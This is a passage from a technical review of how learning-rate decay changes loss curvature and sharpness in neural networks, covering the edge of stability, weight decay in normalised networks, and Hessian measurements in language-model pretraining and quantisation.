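| 10 | 0.0031 | 5.48 | 1,768 |
| 20 | 0.0026 | 4.47 | 1,719 |
| 30 | 0.0023 | 4.02 | 1,748 |
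| 40 | 0.0021 | 3.91 | 1,862 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 3.54 | 1,686 |

They take this as evidence that the network also moves toward flatter regions at a learning rate of 0.01. But the last column, calculated from their figures, hardly changes. The measured sharpness fell almost in proportion to the training loss, as expected with cross-entropy when a network is already confident. More confident predictions could explain most of this result even if the network stayed in the same region.

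Iyer and colleagues propose that flat minima are rarer than sharp ones, so a network needs many large steps to find one. In their account, the network jumps between separate minima rather than drifting slowly through a connected region of low loss. In support, they report that training for 10,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001 did not match the test accuracy of 200 epochs on the usual schedule.

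The drift model also predicts that result. The speed of the drift is proportional to η², so 10,000 epochs at 0.001 produce about as much drift as one epoch at 0.1. Li, Wang and Arora suggest that a low learning rate can select equally good solutions given more time, but that may take far longer than anyone would train.

### Late decay and the smallest weights

Ren, Ma and Ying (2024), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefits of Late Learning Rate Decay*, trained a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.1 for 1,000 epochs. From epoch 200 onward, they branched off many copies, cut the rate to 0.01 and trained each for another 1,000 epochs. Once the training loss had levelled off, at around epoch 500, the timing of the cut had little effect on the later training loss, but later cuts led to lower test loss.

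To explain this, they analyse a model with weights w and output ‖w‖^γ wᵀx, where x is the input and γ stands for the depth of a network. There are more weights than training examples, so many choices of w fit the data exactly. Training has three phases:

1. At the high learning rate, the weights approach the set of solutions with zero training loss.
2. At the same rate, they drift along this set toward the solution with the smallest norm.
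3. After the cut, they settle quickly onto a nearby solution.

The second phase takes on the order of 1/η² steps, and the proof assumes label noise. Cutting the learning rate before this phase ends leaves the weights at a solution with a larger norm than necessary.

In this model, smaller weights can mean a flatter loss because, at an exact fit and for a fixed direction of w, the curvature is proportional to ‖w‖^(2γ). With γ = 2, halving the norm divides the curvature by 16. With γ = 0, the model is ordinary linear regression, whose Hessian never changes, and the drift vanishes.

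Ren and colleagues did not measure sharpness in the VGG-11, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about curvature. They also argue that a preference for flat minima is not a sufficient explanation, because it does not account for why the training loss should be flatter near the minimum of the test loss.

### Choosing a region and lowering the curvature within it

Training for a long time at a high learning rate can move the network to a flatter region of the loss, while cutting the rate can change the curvature within the region the network is already in. Both can lead to low sharpness at the end of training, but they happen at different times. The drift toward flatter regions slows at least a hundredfold when the rate is cut tenfold, so it cannot explain a sudden contraction of the Hessian spectrum just after the cut.

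In the two-variable example, at y = 3 and η = 0.1, with x at its typical distance of 0.1 from the floor, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 10.036 and −0.026. After η is cut to 0.01 and x settles, they are about 10.002 and −0.001. The cut lowers the sharpness by only 0.3 per cent, whereas about 360 more steps at the high rate would have halved it. In a real network, the cut could have a much larger effect, either because the walls flatten toward the floor or because the predictions become more confident.

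But the negative eigenvalue almost disappears after the cut. Wei and Schwab argue that many of the small negative eigenvalues in trained networks arise because the weights are slightly above the floor. They predicted that the sum of the negative eigenvalues would be proportional to the training loss, and tested this by training a network with 6,220 weights on 500 MNIST images, using learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 5 to 250. The sum was nearly proportional to the loss. This could help explain why the negative eigenvalues also shrank in the ResNet-32 of Ghorbani and colleagues.

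| Experiment | Comparison | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and Schwab | Floor points during training at a constant rate | The high-rate phase selects a flatter region |
| Wang and Roberts | Early and late cuts, full batch | Large steps select a flatter region without batch noise |
| Iyer and colleagues | Short and long phases at 0.1 | The high-rate phase selects a flatter region, though time at low rates also varied |
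| Damian and colleagues | Before and after training with label noise | Label noise moves the network to a flatter region |
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Just before and after one cut | The cut lowers curvature within a region |

The schedules of 10 to 80 epochs that Jastrzębski and colleagues tested probably involve both effects. One could measure the two separately by saving checkpoints during a long run at a learning rate of 0.1. Running full-batch gradient descent from each checkpoint with very small steps, and stopping at the same training loss each time, would give the curvature near the minimum. Differences in this curvature between checkpoints would show how much the high-rate phase had changed the region. To measure the effect of the cut, one could lower the rate at each checkpoint and track the sharpness over the next few hundred steps, which is too short a time for much further drift.

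## What makes sharpness rise after a drop

In many networks, sharpness grows during training until it reaches the stability limit, 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate raises that limit, so sharpness can grow again. In networks with normalisation layers, weight decay adds a slower effect. It gradually shrinks the weights after the cut, which raises the measured sharpness even if the network still computes the same function.

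### How far sharpness grows when nothing stops it

Cohen and colleagues measured this growth, called progressive sharpening, by simulating gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Gradient flow is stable at any sharpness, so it shows how far sharpness would rise without a limit. In a VGG with batch normalisation, trained on all of CIFAR-10, sharpness rose from 6.4 to 2,227.6. In two other networks, it rose so high that the simulation became too slow to finish. In a VGG without normalisation, sharpness had risen from 0.64 to 2,461.8 by the time the network reached 37 per cent accuracy.

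Keeping the normalised VGG's sharpness below the stability limit throughout training would require a learning rate under 0.0009, and training would take more than 16,600 steps. At a rate of 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps. The stability limit at that rate is 12.5, so practical learning rates can hold sharpness far below the level it would otherwise reach.

Some networks sharpen much less than others. When Cohen and colleagues fitted polynomials with a small tanh network, sharpness rose by a factor of 1.2 for degree 3, 3.2 for degree 4 and 63.5 for degree 5. It also rose more in deep or narrow networks and with larger training sets. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that sharpening is also stronger with larger batches and weaker at higher SGD learning rates. On an easy task, sharpness may therefore never reach the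 higher level that a learning rate cut allows.

One way sharpness can rise is that the weights grow as the network fits its target. Suppose the output is the product of d equal weights, each starting at 0.5, and the target is 4. Each weight's effect on the output is the product of the other weights, so it increases as they grow. With squared loss, the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix is the squared length of the output's gradient. As the network learns the target, this eigenvalue rises from 0.5 to 8 for d = 2 and from 0.06 to 32 for d = 4.

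*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that theorists have proved progressive sharpening for deep linear networks, whose layers simply multiply, but that realistic networks still lack a quantitative explanation. Other recent work finds different causes in different models:

- *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that sharpness rises in a tiny classifier with logistic loss because the margins move toward zero. They start beyond 5 in size, where the output curvature is below 0.007, and end below 0.5, where it is above 0.23. This is the reverse of the collapse that confident predictions cause.
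- *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) solves a deep linear model in which imbalance in the label noise is the main cause of sharpening. The solution holds for small learning rates and does not cover the edge of stability.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers and many learning rates, using batches of 4,096. Away from the edge of stability, the sharpness curves almost coincided after they multiplied each learning rate by the optimiser's total gain, which is 1/(1 − β) for ordinary momentum. The model and the data therefore seem to determine how sharpness grows, while the optimiser determines where it stops. At very low learning rates, sharpness ended below its initial value, even after 200,000 steps.

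### How gradient descent holds sharpness at the limit

When sharpness passes 2/η in a real network, gradient descent starts to diverge but then recovers. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain the recovery through the third derivatives of the loss. A loss with two weights is enough to show how this works:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − y.

The walls of this valley have curvature y, and the loss along the floor falls as y grows, so training moves the weights toward steeper walls. One step of gradient descent changes x to (1 − ηy)x and adds η(1 − ½x²) to y. At η = 0.1 the limit is 20. Starting there with x = 0.1 gives:

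| Step | Distance from the floor | Curvature of the walls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 21.0 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 21.9 |
| 25 | 1.52 | 22.2 |
| 32 | 4.64 | 19.8 |
| 38 | 1.01 | 16.6 |

For a general loss, let S be the sharpness, u the top eigenvector of the Hessian, x the displacement along u, and s the excess of S over 2/η. Two constants describe the surroundings. The first, α = −∇L·∇S, measures how strongly a gradient step raises sharpness. The second, β = ‖∇S‖², measures how quickly sharpness changes with the weights. Each cycle has four stages:

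1. While x is small, every step raises sharpness by about ηα. This is progressive sharpening.
2. Once s is positive, each step multiplies x by −(1 + ηs), so the weights swing from wall to wall in growing oscillations.
3. The swings add a term ½x²∇³L(u, u) to the gradient. The vector ∇³L(u, u) equals ∇S, so this term moves the weights toward lower sharpness, whichever wall they are on. Sharpness now changes by η(α − ½βx²) per step, and it falls when x exceeds √(2α/β).
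4. When sharpness drops below 2/η, the oscillations shrink and the cycle starts again.

In the two-weight example, α and β are both 1, so the curvature starts to fall once x passes 1.41.

Training still makes progress in all the other directions. Damian, Nichani and Lee prove that, under their assumptions, gradient descent stays close to a path that lowers the loss while keeping S at or below 2/η. They assume that α is positive and that only one eigenvalue is at the limit. The second assumption can fail. Cohen and colleagues saw each of the top six eigenvalues rise to about 2/η with squared loss.

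The argument explains why sharpness stays near the limit once it gets there. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, asks why training reaches the limit at all. Let dₖ be the k-th step and rₖ a weighted average of the curvature along it. Each step changes the loss by −½‖dₖ‖²(2/η − rₖ), and adding up K steps gives

Σ ‖dₖ‖²(2/η − rₖ) = 2(L₀ − L_K).

The loss can only fall by a limited amount, so the right-hand side is bounded above. If the sum of the squared step lengths grows without bound, the average of rₖ, weighted by those squared lengths, must reach or approach 2/η. A run that converges first can finish well below 2/η because its squared step lengths have a finite sum.

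### Cutting the rate at the edge of stability

Suppose the sharpness is 20 and the learning rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01, which raises the limit from 20 to 200. Each step now multiplies x by 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.8, so ten steps shrink the oscillations to about a tenth of their size and the term −½βx² to about a hundredth. Little then opposes progressive sharpening, so sharpness should start to rise almost immediately.

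Cohen and colleagues tested this with full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They trained a fully connected network with tanh units and a convolutional network with ReLU units, each with squared loss and with cross-entropy. Once a run had reached the edge of stability, they cut the learning rate. They chose the moment of each cut by hand, but say they did not cherry-pick it. In all four combinations, sharpness began to rise as soon as the rate fell, and kept rising until it reached the new limit or training ended.

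In their main-text example, they trained at η = 2/200, where the limit is 200, and cut the rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. This cut is much smaller than the usual tenfold one, and the new limit, 300, is easier to reach. After a tenfold cut, sharpness has further to climb and each step raises it less. If α stayed constant, sharpness would take 90 times as many steps to climb from 20 to 200 at a learning rate of 0.01 as from 0 to 20 at 0.1. In practice α also tends to shrink as the gradient gets smaller, so many runs will end before sharpness reaches the new limit.

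These experiments are good evidence that the old limit was keeping sharpness from growing. Sharpness had stopped growing at a constant learning rate, and raising the limit was enough to restart the growth.

### Why cross-entropy did not prevent the rise

Sharpness also rose after the learning rate was cut in training with cross-entropy, even though more confident predictions should lower the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. This fits the earlier finding that this curvature falls mainly at the end of training. Before then, sharpness can still rise because the outputs become more sensitive to the weights.

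These experiments also differ in several ways from the one in which the spectrum contracted:

| | Ghorbani and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Batch | 128 images | All images |
| Momentum | Yes | No |
| Batch normalisation | Yes | No |
| Before the cut | About 100 epochs of training | Sharpness at the limit |
| Sharpness after the cut | Fell | Rose |

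Batch normalisation alone probably does not explain the difference, since the normalised VGG sharpened greatly under gradient flow. However, it can complicate the measurement of sharpness. In some normalised networks trained with very small steps, Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness levelled off below 2/η at the weights but just above 2/η at points between consecutive steps. Sharpness measured at saved checkpoints could then be below 2/η even though the network was at the edge of stability.

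The stage of training and the batch size seem more important. Cutting the learning rate η can restart the growth of sharpness only if the limit of 2/η had stopped it, and with small batches, sharpness often levels off well below that limit.

### Why small batches lower the plateau

Each step of SGD depends on the curvature of the loss on one batch, which can be much higher than the curvature of the average loss. Suppose two examples have losses with curvature 0 and 8 and a shared minimum, and SGD trains on one at a time. The average loss has curvature 4, so full-batch gradient descent would be stable up to η = 0.5. But SGD diverges above η = 0.25, because each step on the second example then overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and steps on the first don't move the weights.

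Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, capture this effect with a quantity they call batch sharpness:

E[gᵀH_B g] / E[‖g‖²],

where g is the gradient on a batch, H_B is the Hessian on the same batch, and E is the average over batches. It measures the curvature that SGD meets along its own steps. In the example it is 8, because the flat example has no gradient and adds nothing to either average. SGD therefore reaches the limit of 2/η when the ordinary sharpness is only half as high.

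In a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet-14, each trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there, whatever the batch size. The ordinary sharpness stopped rising once batch sharpness reached that level. It settled at a lower value, and smaller batches lowered it further. No simple formula predicted this value, which also depended on the run's history.

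Agarwala and Pennington (2024), in *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability*, derive another limit for squared loss, which depends on the whole spectrum. When B is small compared with the dataset, their measure of noise is approximately

K ≈ (η/B) Σ λᵢ/(2 − ηλᵢ),

where B is the batch size and λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix. SGD becomes unstable when K reaches 1. For example, with η = 0.1 and B = 128, a network with 128 eigenvalues of 10 is already at this limit, although its sharpness is half of 2/η. When every ηλᵢ is small, K is about η/(2B) times the trace. The limit on the trace is then 2B/η, or 2,560 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 25,600 at 0.01.

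In their experiments, K settled near 1 in small-batch training. They also analyse why sharpness grows more slowly with small batches, an effect they call conservative sharpening. In a simplified model, batch noise slows the growth of large eigenvalues more than that of small ones. The sharpness of networks trained with small batches may therefore be far from 2/η both because training reaches another limit first and because sharpness grows more slowly.

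Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extend the self-stabilisation argument to SGD. Gradient noise of variance σ² along the top eigenvector keeps the weights oscillating even when s is negative. For sharpness to stay constant, the average of x² must be 2α/β. For the average of x² to stay constant, the shrinking of old oscillations must cancel the noise that each step adds, so −2ηs(2α/β) ≈ η²σ². Solving for s gives a plateau at about

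2/η − ηβσ²/(4α).

The formula matched measurements on several kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10. If α, β and σ² stayed the same, cutting the learning rate tenfold would multiply the first term by ten and divide the second by ten. But α may be small late in training, which would make the gap below 2/η wide.

An experiment by Andreyev and Beneventano is hard to reconcile with this explanation. When they added random noise to full-batch gradients, sharpness did not level off below 2/η, even when the noise had the same covariance as SGD noise. It leveled off below 2/η only when the noise preserved the structure of real batches. The formula depends only on the variance of the gradient noise, so it probably omits part of the effect of curvature differences between batches.

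### Cuts under SGD

Below the limit, SGD noise tends to lower sharpness while progressive sharpening raises it. In the previous section's two-weight model, with wall curvature 10, h′ = 1 and σ² = 1, noise lowers the curvature by about 0.0005 per step at η = 0.1. If α is 0.005, progressive sharpening raises it by the same amount. After a cut to η = 0.01, noise lowers the curvature by 0.000003 per step, while sharpening raises it by 0.00005. The noise effect is roughly proportional to η² and the sharpening effect to η, so a cut shifts the balance towards sharpening unless α falls too.

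Andreyev and Beneventano cut the learning rate partway through SGD training, using 32,000 CIFAR-10 images so that the network still had enough left to learn. Batch sharpness first dipped, which they could not fully explain, and then grew toward the new limit. Ordinary sharpness also rose, but it levelled off lower than in a run that had used the smaller rate from the start. Training at a high learning rate can therefore have a lasting effect even when sharpness rises after the cut.

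Increasing the batch size also restarted sharpening in these experiments. This complicates the test suggested earlier, which replaces a learning rate cut with a larger batch. A larger batch leaves 2/η unchanged but narrows the gap between batch sharpness and ordinary sharpness so, like a learning rate cut, it gives ordinary sharpness room to grow.

*Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports similar interventions with momentum. With small batches, cutting the learning rate immediately lowered the training loss and let batch sharpness rise to a higher plateau. At intermediate batch sizes, such interventions raised the limit on batch sharpness, but sharpness stayed close to its old path because the network had already effectively converged.

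This helps explain how a late cut can lower sharpness. If the network has little left to learn, α is small and the higher limit has almost no effect. Sharpness can then fall because the output curvature falls or because the weights descend to a less curved part of the valley. Measuring α and batch sharpness just before the cut could test this explanation in the ResNet-32 whose spectrum contracted. The explanation would fit if α was close to zero or batch sharpness was well below 2/η.

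A very deep cut can have a similar result because it slows training. For small steps, progress along the gradient flow path depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so 10,000 steps at 0.001 cover about as much of the path as 100 steps at 0.1. Cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the sharpness limit a hundred times higher, but the network may barely move toward it.

### Weight decay can stop the growth early

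Weight decay barely lowers the stability limit, but it can make sharpness settle well below that limit. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) trained a fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.02 and weight decay γ = 0.02. Weight decay lowered the limit only from 2/η = 100 to 2/η − γ = 99.98, but sharpness settled at about 80. With weaker weight decay, it settled close to the usual limit. In convolutional networks, weight decay slowed the rise in sharpness and damped its oscillations, but did not make it settle well below the limit.

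They attribute the lower plateau to weight decay, which shrinks the weights θ. At each step, this shrinkage changes sharpness by about −ηγ θ·∇S, while progressive sharpening adds ηα. If sharpness increases with the size of the weights, θ·∇S is positive and weight decay opposes sharpening. Once γ θ·∇S exceeds α by more than a small correction, sharpness stops growing before it reaches 2/η. The loss and gradient still oscillate as they do at the edge of stability, so a sharpness below 2/η does not guarantee that training is stable.

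The loss gradient and weight decay both change sharpness in proportion to η, so a learning rate cut does not directly change which effect is stronger. But the gradient's term, α, tends to shrink as the gradient shrinks, while weight decay's term, γ θ·∇S, does not necessarily. After a late cut, weight decay could therefore keep sharpness from rising toward the new, higher stability threshold, or even make sharpness fall.

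In normalised networks, weight decay can have the opposite effect and push sharpness up, because shrinking the weights raises the curvature.

### Shrinking weights in normalised networks

Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, study networks in which multiplying all the trained weights by any positive constant leaves the loss unchanged. This property is called scale invariance. It holds if normalisation layers follow the trained layers and the output layer is fixed. Differentiating L(cw) = L(w) twice with respect to w gives

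∇²L(cw) = ∇²L(w)/c².

Halving the weights therefore multiplies every eigenvalue of the Hessian by four.

Two effects determine the size of the weights. The gradient of a scale-invariant loss is always perpendicular to the weights, so every gradient step makes them slightly longer, just as a step sideways from a point on a circle ends outside it. Weight decay makes them shorter. Let G be the squared norm of the weights and τ the total variance of the gradient noise when the weights are rescaled to length one. The actual noise variance is τ/G, so if the average gradient is small enough to ignore, G changes per step by about

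−2ηγG + η²τ/G.

The two terms cancel when G = √(ητ/(2γ)), so the equilibrium squared norm is proportional to √(η/γ). If the learning rate falls tenfold and τ stays the same, G eventually falls by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The raw sharpness then rises by the same factor, even if the direction of the weights and the function they compute do not change.

The change is slow. From the same equation, G² approaches its new equilibrium exponentially at a rate of 4ηγ per step, so the time needed is of order 1/(ηγ). For a cut from 0.1 to 0.01 with γ = 0.0005, starting from equilibrium:

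| Steps after the cut | Squared norm, relative to before | Raw curvature, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 20,000 | 0.84 | 1.19 |
| 50,000 | 0.66 | 1.52 |
| 150,000 | 0.38 | 2.63 |
| Equilibrium | 0.32 | 3.16 |

With 50,000 training images and batches of 128, 20,000 steps are about 51 epochs, so much of the change would come after a typical second stage has ended. Momentum with β = 0.9 makes the steps effectively ten times as long, so the change would take about a tenth as many. Even then, this effect is too slow to explain a jump in sharpness within the first few hundred steps.

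The factor of 3.2 holds only if the weights are at equilibrium before the cut, weight decay and the noise τ stay constant, and the whole loss is scale-invariant, which is not quite true of networks with a trainable output layer. Li, Lyu and Arora found τ roughly constant in their experiments, but it could fall in a network that fits its training set closely. If τ dropped tenfold along with the learning rate, the squared norm would eventually fall tenfold and the raw curvature would rise tenfold. Without weight decay, the norm can only grow, and that growth lowers the raw curvature.

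They also tested whether the equilibrium depends on the earlier training schedule. They trained a 32-layer residual network with five different random schedules for 500 epochs, then gave all five runs the same learning rate and weight decay. The weight norms converged to similar values, as did the training and test accuracy. Given enough time, the current learning rate and weight decay therefore seem to determine the weight norm, regardless of the earlier schedule.

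### Correcting for the size of the weights

*Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (Lyu, Li and Arora, 2022) defines spherical sharpness as the sharpness after rescaling the weights to length one. For a scale-invariant loss, this equals the raw sharpness multiplied by the squared norm of the weights. If the raw sharpness rises from 10 to 31.6 while the squared norm falls from 40 to 12.65, the spherical sharpness stays at about 400, so the rise in raw sharpness comes entirely from the smaller weights.

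Raw and spherical sharpness can move in opposite directions. Lyu and colleagues trained a scale-invariant VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and weight decay. The network classified every training image correctly after about 680 steps, but the spherical sharpness kept falling for tens of thousands more. In their theory, the gradient is small near a minimum, so weight decay shrinks the weights and the raw sharpness climbs to 2/η. The resulting oscillations then move the weights toward directions with lower spherical sharpness. The effect disappeared when they removed either batch normalisation or weight decay.

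The same correction changes how far sharpness can rise after a learning rate cut. The limit on spherical sharpness is about 2G/η. A tenfold cut in η immediately raises this limit tenfold, because G has not yet changed. In a normalised network with weight decay, G then falls toward its new equilibrium, and if training continues for long enough, the limit settles at only about 3.2 times its value before the cut.

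Reporting the squared weight norm next to the raw sharpness would help separate the two causes of a rise. Growth toward a higher stability limit should raise both raw and spherical sharpness, and it can begin within a few steps of the cut. Shrinking weights raise only the raw sharpness, over thousands of steps. One overall norm does not fully correct for this when each layer has its own normalisation, because one layer's weights can grow while another's shrink. Rescaling each normalised layer's weights to a fixed norm before computing the Hessian would remove this ambiguity.

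## Learning-rate decay and sharpness in language models

In most of the language models that researchers have measured, curvature rises when the learning rate decays, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues saw it fall in their ResNet-32. This matters because developers usually change a language model's weights after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. They fine-tune the model on new data or quantise it, which rounds the weights to fewer bits. A weight change of the same size raises the loss more in a sharper region.

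### Curvature with and without decay

In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) trained a transformer with 160 million weights on up to 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They kept the learning rate constant in the main run and decayed it in branches at several points between 12 billion and 82 billion tokens. They estimated the sharpness by power iteration and the Hessian trace by Hutchinson's method.

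The trace and the largest eigenvalue both rose sharply whenever the learning rate decayed. The trace stayed stable while the rate was constant. The largest eigenvalue also rose early in the constant phase, but the rest of the top 25 stayed low, whereas all 25 rose during a decay.

This experiment comes close to the controlled test that is missing for the ResNet-32. Each branch shares its earlier weights with a run that continued at the constant rate. The surge also came at a different token count in each branch, so longer training alone cannot explain it. But the rate fell gradually, so the experiment does not show how quickly curvature responds to an abrupt cut.

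The trace also rose in a larger model. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. They held the learning rate at its peak of 0.0003 until the end in some runs, and in others used a warmup-stable-decay, cosine or linear schedule that ended at zero or a tenth of the peak.

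The Hessian trace of the 1-billion-weight model, measured on held-out pretraining text and on fine-tuning data, climbed steadily under the cosine and linear schedules and rose during the final decay under warmup-stable-decay. On both datasets, the models with a decayed rate ended with a trace about two to three times that of the constant-rate model. The paper uses "sharpness" to mean the trace, so these figures do not show how far the largest eigenvalue rose.

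Yano and colleagues also cite a 2025 workshop paper by Belloni, Noci and Orvieto, which reports that sharpness rises during decay across different architectures. Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness in language models and found that it also rose during decay.

### Adding noise to the weights of larger models

Computing Hessian eigenvalues takes too much computation for models with several billion weights. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, by Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, therefore uses a substitute, which is how much the model's predictions change when one adds a little random noise to every weight. The measure is

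E[KL(p(θ + ε), p(θ))],

where p(θ) is the predicted distribution over the next token, ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.00001, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. They averaged it over about 4,000 text samples, with ten draws of the noise for each batch.

For such small noise, the divergence is approximately ½εᵀFε, where F is the Fisher information matrix. Its average over the noise is ½σ²Tr(F). With softmax cross-entropy, F equals the Gauss-Newton matrix, so the measure follows that matrix's trace more directly than it follows the sharpness. The trace and the sharpness can change separately, but Rofin, Varre and Flammarion found that the measure closely followed the largest Hessian eigenvalue across checkpoints of Pythia-14m, which is small enough for both to be computed.

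They then applied the measure to released checkpoints of five larger models. Two of these, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, were trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. In both, the measure was flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate decayed. The timing suggests that the decay caused the rise, but other changes late in pretraining, such as a new mixture of training data, could have contributed.

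A controlled test did not reproduce the rise. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion took a SmolLM3 checkpoint from late in the constant-rate phase and trained it for 2,000 more steps, once at a constant rate of 0.0002 and once with a linear decay to zero over the last 1,000 steps. The measure behaved similarly in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suggest that the different training data or the short run could explain this, and they do not claim to have shown causation.

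The short run is a plausible explanation. A linear decay to zero over 1,000 steps allows about as much movement as 500 steps at the full rate. It also covered only 2 billion tokens, while the original decay covered about a trillion. The branches of the 160-million-weight transformer therefore remain the better evidence that decay raises curvature.

### Abrupt drops and the edge of stability

Language-model schedules rarely include abrupt cuts, but Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested them on a model with 43 million weights trained with AdamW. At each checkpoint, they estimated the critical learning rate, above which training would diverge if the loss were exactly quadratic:

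1. Replace the loss on each batch with its quadratic approximation at the checkpoint, and keep Adam's rescaling of the weights fixed.
2. Add a penalty that cancels the negative curvature, which would otherwise make the quadratic model diverge at every learning rate.
3. Simulate 50 training steps at several multiples of the current learning rate.
4. Take the smallest multiple at which the weights move beyond a very large cutoff.

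If this multiple is between 0.9 and 1.1, the run counts as being at the edge of stability. Before the drop, all six runs met this condition at most checkpoints. Afterwards, the results depended on the size of the drop and on the starting rate:

| Rate before the drop | Rate after, as a fraction | Checkpoints back at the edge | Critical rate after the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.6 | None | Median 1.3 times the new rate |
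| 0.002 | 0.45 | None | Median 1.4 times the new rate |
| 0.002 | 0.3 | None | Above every tested multiple at 35 of 41 checkpoints |
| 0.008 | 0.7 | 26 of 36 | Often close to the new rate |
| 0.004 | 0.7 | 7 of 36 | Sometimes close to the new rate |
| 0.0005 | 0.7 | None | Not close to the new rate |

A run can leave the edge of stability while its sharpness rises. Suppose plain gradient descent has a sharpness of 20 at η = 0.1, exactly at the limit, and the learning rate drops to 0.03. The limit rises to about 67, so if the sharpness then doubles to 40, training is still well below the limit.

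The first two rows suggest that something like this happened. If the critical rate had not changed after the drop, it would have been about 1.7 times the new rate in the first row and 2.2 times in the second. The measured medians were 1.3 and 1.4 times the new rate, so the critical rate had fallen to about 78 and 63 per cent of its earlier value. Greater curvature lowers the critical rate, so the curvature as rescaled by Adam probably rose in both runs.

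This is an inference from their figures, because the critical rate also depends on how much the Hessian differs between batches. In the third row, if the critical rate had not changed, it would be 3.3 times the new learning rate. The simulations show only that the critical rate was above the tested range, so we cannot tell from them whether curvature rose or fell.

In language models, as in the ResNet-32, negative eigenvalues move toward zero when the learning rate decays. When Cai and colleagues decayed the rate linearly, the most negative eigenvalue after Adam's rescaling rose from about −850 to between −540 and −56 once the rate was below half its peak. This fits Wei and Schwab's argument that many negative eigenvalues arise because the weights are above the valley floor. Moving toward the floor could therefore remove negative curvature in both kinds of network, even if their largest positive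 eigenvalues move in opposite directions.

Batch size also matters. In the same 43-million-weight model, training stayed near the edge of stability with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences but left it early with batches of 256. With the smaller batches, the stability limit was probably not restricting curvature for most of the run, so cutting the learning rate would have had less effect on curvature.

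### Why language models may differ from image classifiers

These experiments were not designed to explain why language models and image classifiers differ, so the explanations below are inferences.

Text stays unpredictable however good the model becomes, so the output curvature cannot collapse as it can in a classifier that becomes confident, where it can fall ninefold. In the GPT-2 runs of Liu and colleagues, decaying the learning rate lowered the loss from about 3.21 to 3.15. Roughly, if the model gave equal probability to some number of possible next tokens, these losses would correspond to about 25 and 23 tokens, and the trace of the output curvature would fall only from 0.960 to 0.957.

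If the output curvature hardly changes, the doubling or tripling of the Hessian trace that Yano and colleagues measured must have another main cause, most likely that the model's outputs became more sensitive to its weights. One could check this by measuring the trace of JᵀJ before and after the decay, where J is the matrix of the outputs' first derivatives with respect to the weights.

Language models also train on most of their data only once. The ResNet-32 had trained on each image about a hundred times before its first learning-rate cut, and a classifier at that stage may have little left to learn. A language model that keeps receiving new text cannot lower its loss much by memorising examples, so its gradient can continue to drive progressive sharpening after the stability limit rises. This fits the experiment by Andreyev and Beneventano, in which the classifier still had something to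 learn at the cut and became sharper.

Adam complicates the comparison because its stability limit applies to the curvature after rescaling. Suppose two weights have raw curvatures of 100 and 1, and Adam divides their steps by 10 and 0.1. Both rescaled curvatures are then 10, so the preconditioned sharpness is 10 while the raw sharpness is 100. If the first weight's curvature and typical gradient both double, the raw sharpness rises to 200 but the preconditioned sharpness stays at 10. If instead both weights' typical gradients halve and the curvatures stay the same, the preconditioned sharpness doubles to 20 while the raw sharpness stays at 100.

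The increases in raw sharpness that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues and Yano and colleagues measured therefore do not follow directly from the higher stability limit. The fall in the critical learning rate after the learning-rate drops in Cai and colleagues' work could come partly from smaller gradients. Measuring both kinds of sharpness in the same run would help separate these effects.

Rare tokens can distort the preconditioned sharpness further. The weights for a rare token receive few gradients, so Adam divides their steps by a very small number. If that token appears in the batch used to measure curvature, its weights can dominate the largest eigenvalues. Cai and colleagues reduced this problem by using a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and removing about 6 per cent of the measurement sequences.

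Training the same small transformer twice, once on new text throughout and once for many epochs on a text short enough to memorise, could test the first two explanations directly. If predictability and repetition explain the difference, curvature should rise after a decay in the first run and eventually fall in the second.

### Quantisation error

Quantisation reduces a model's memory use by storing each weight in, for example, 4 bits instead of 16. If the rounding errors are independent, with mean zero and variance s², they raise the loss by about ½s²Tr(H) on average, where H is the Hessian of the loss. A trace two to three times as high would then make this increase two to three times as large. Practical methods use more sophisticated rounding, so the formula is only a rough guide.

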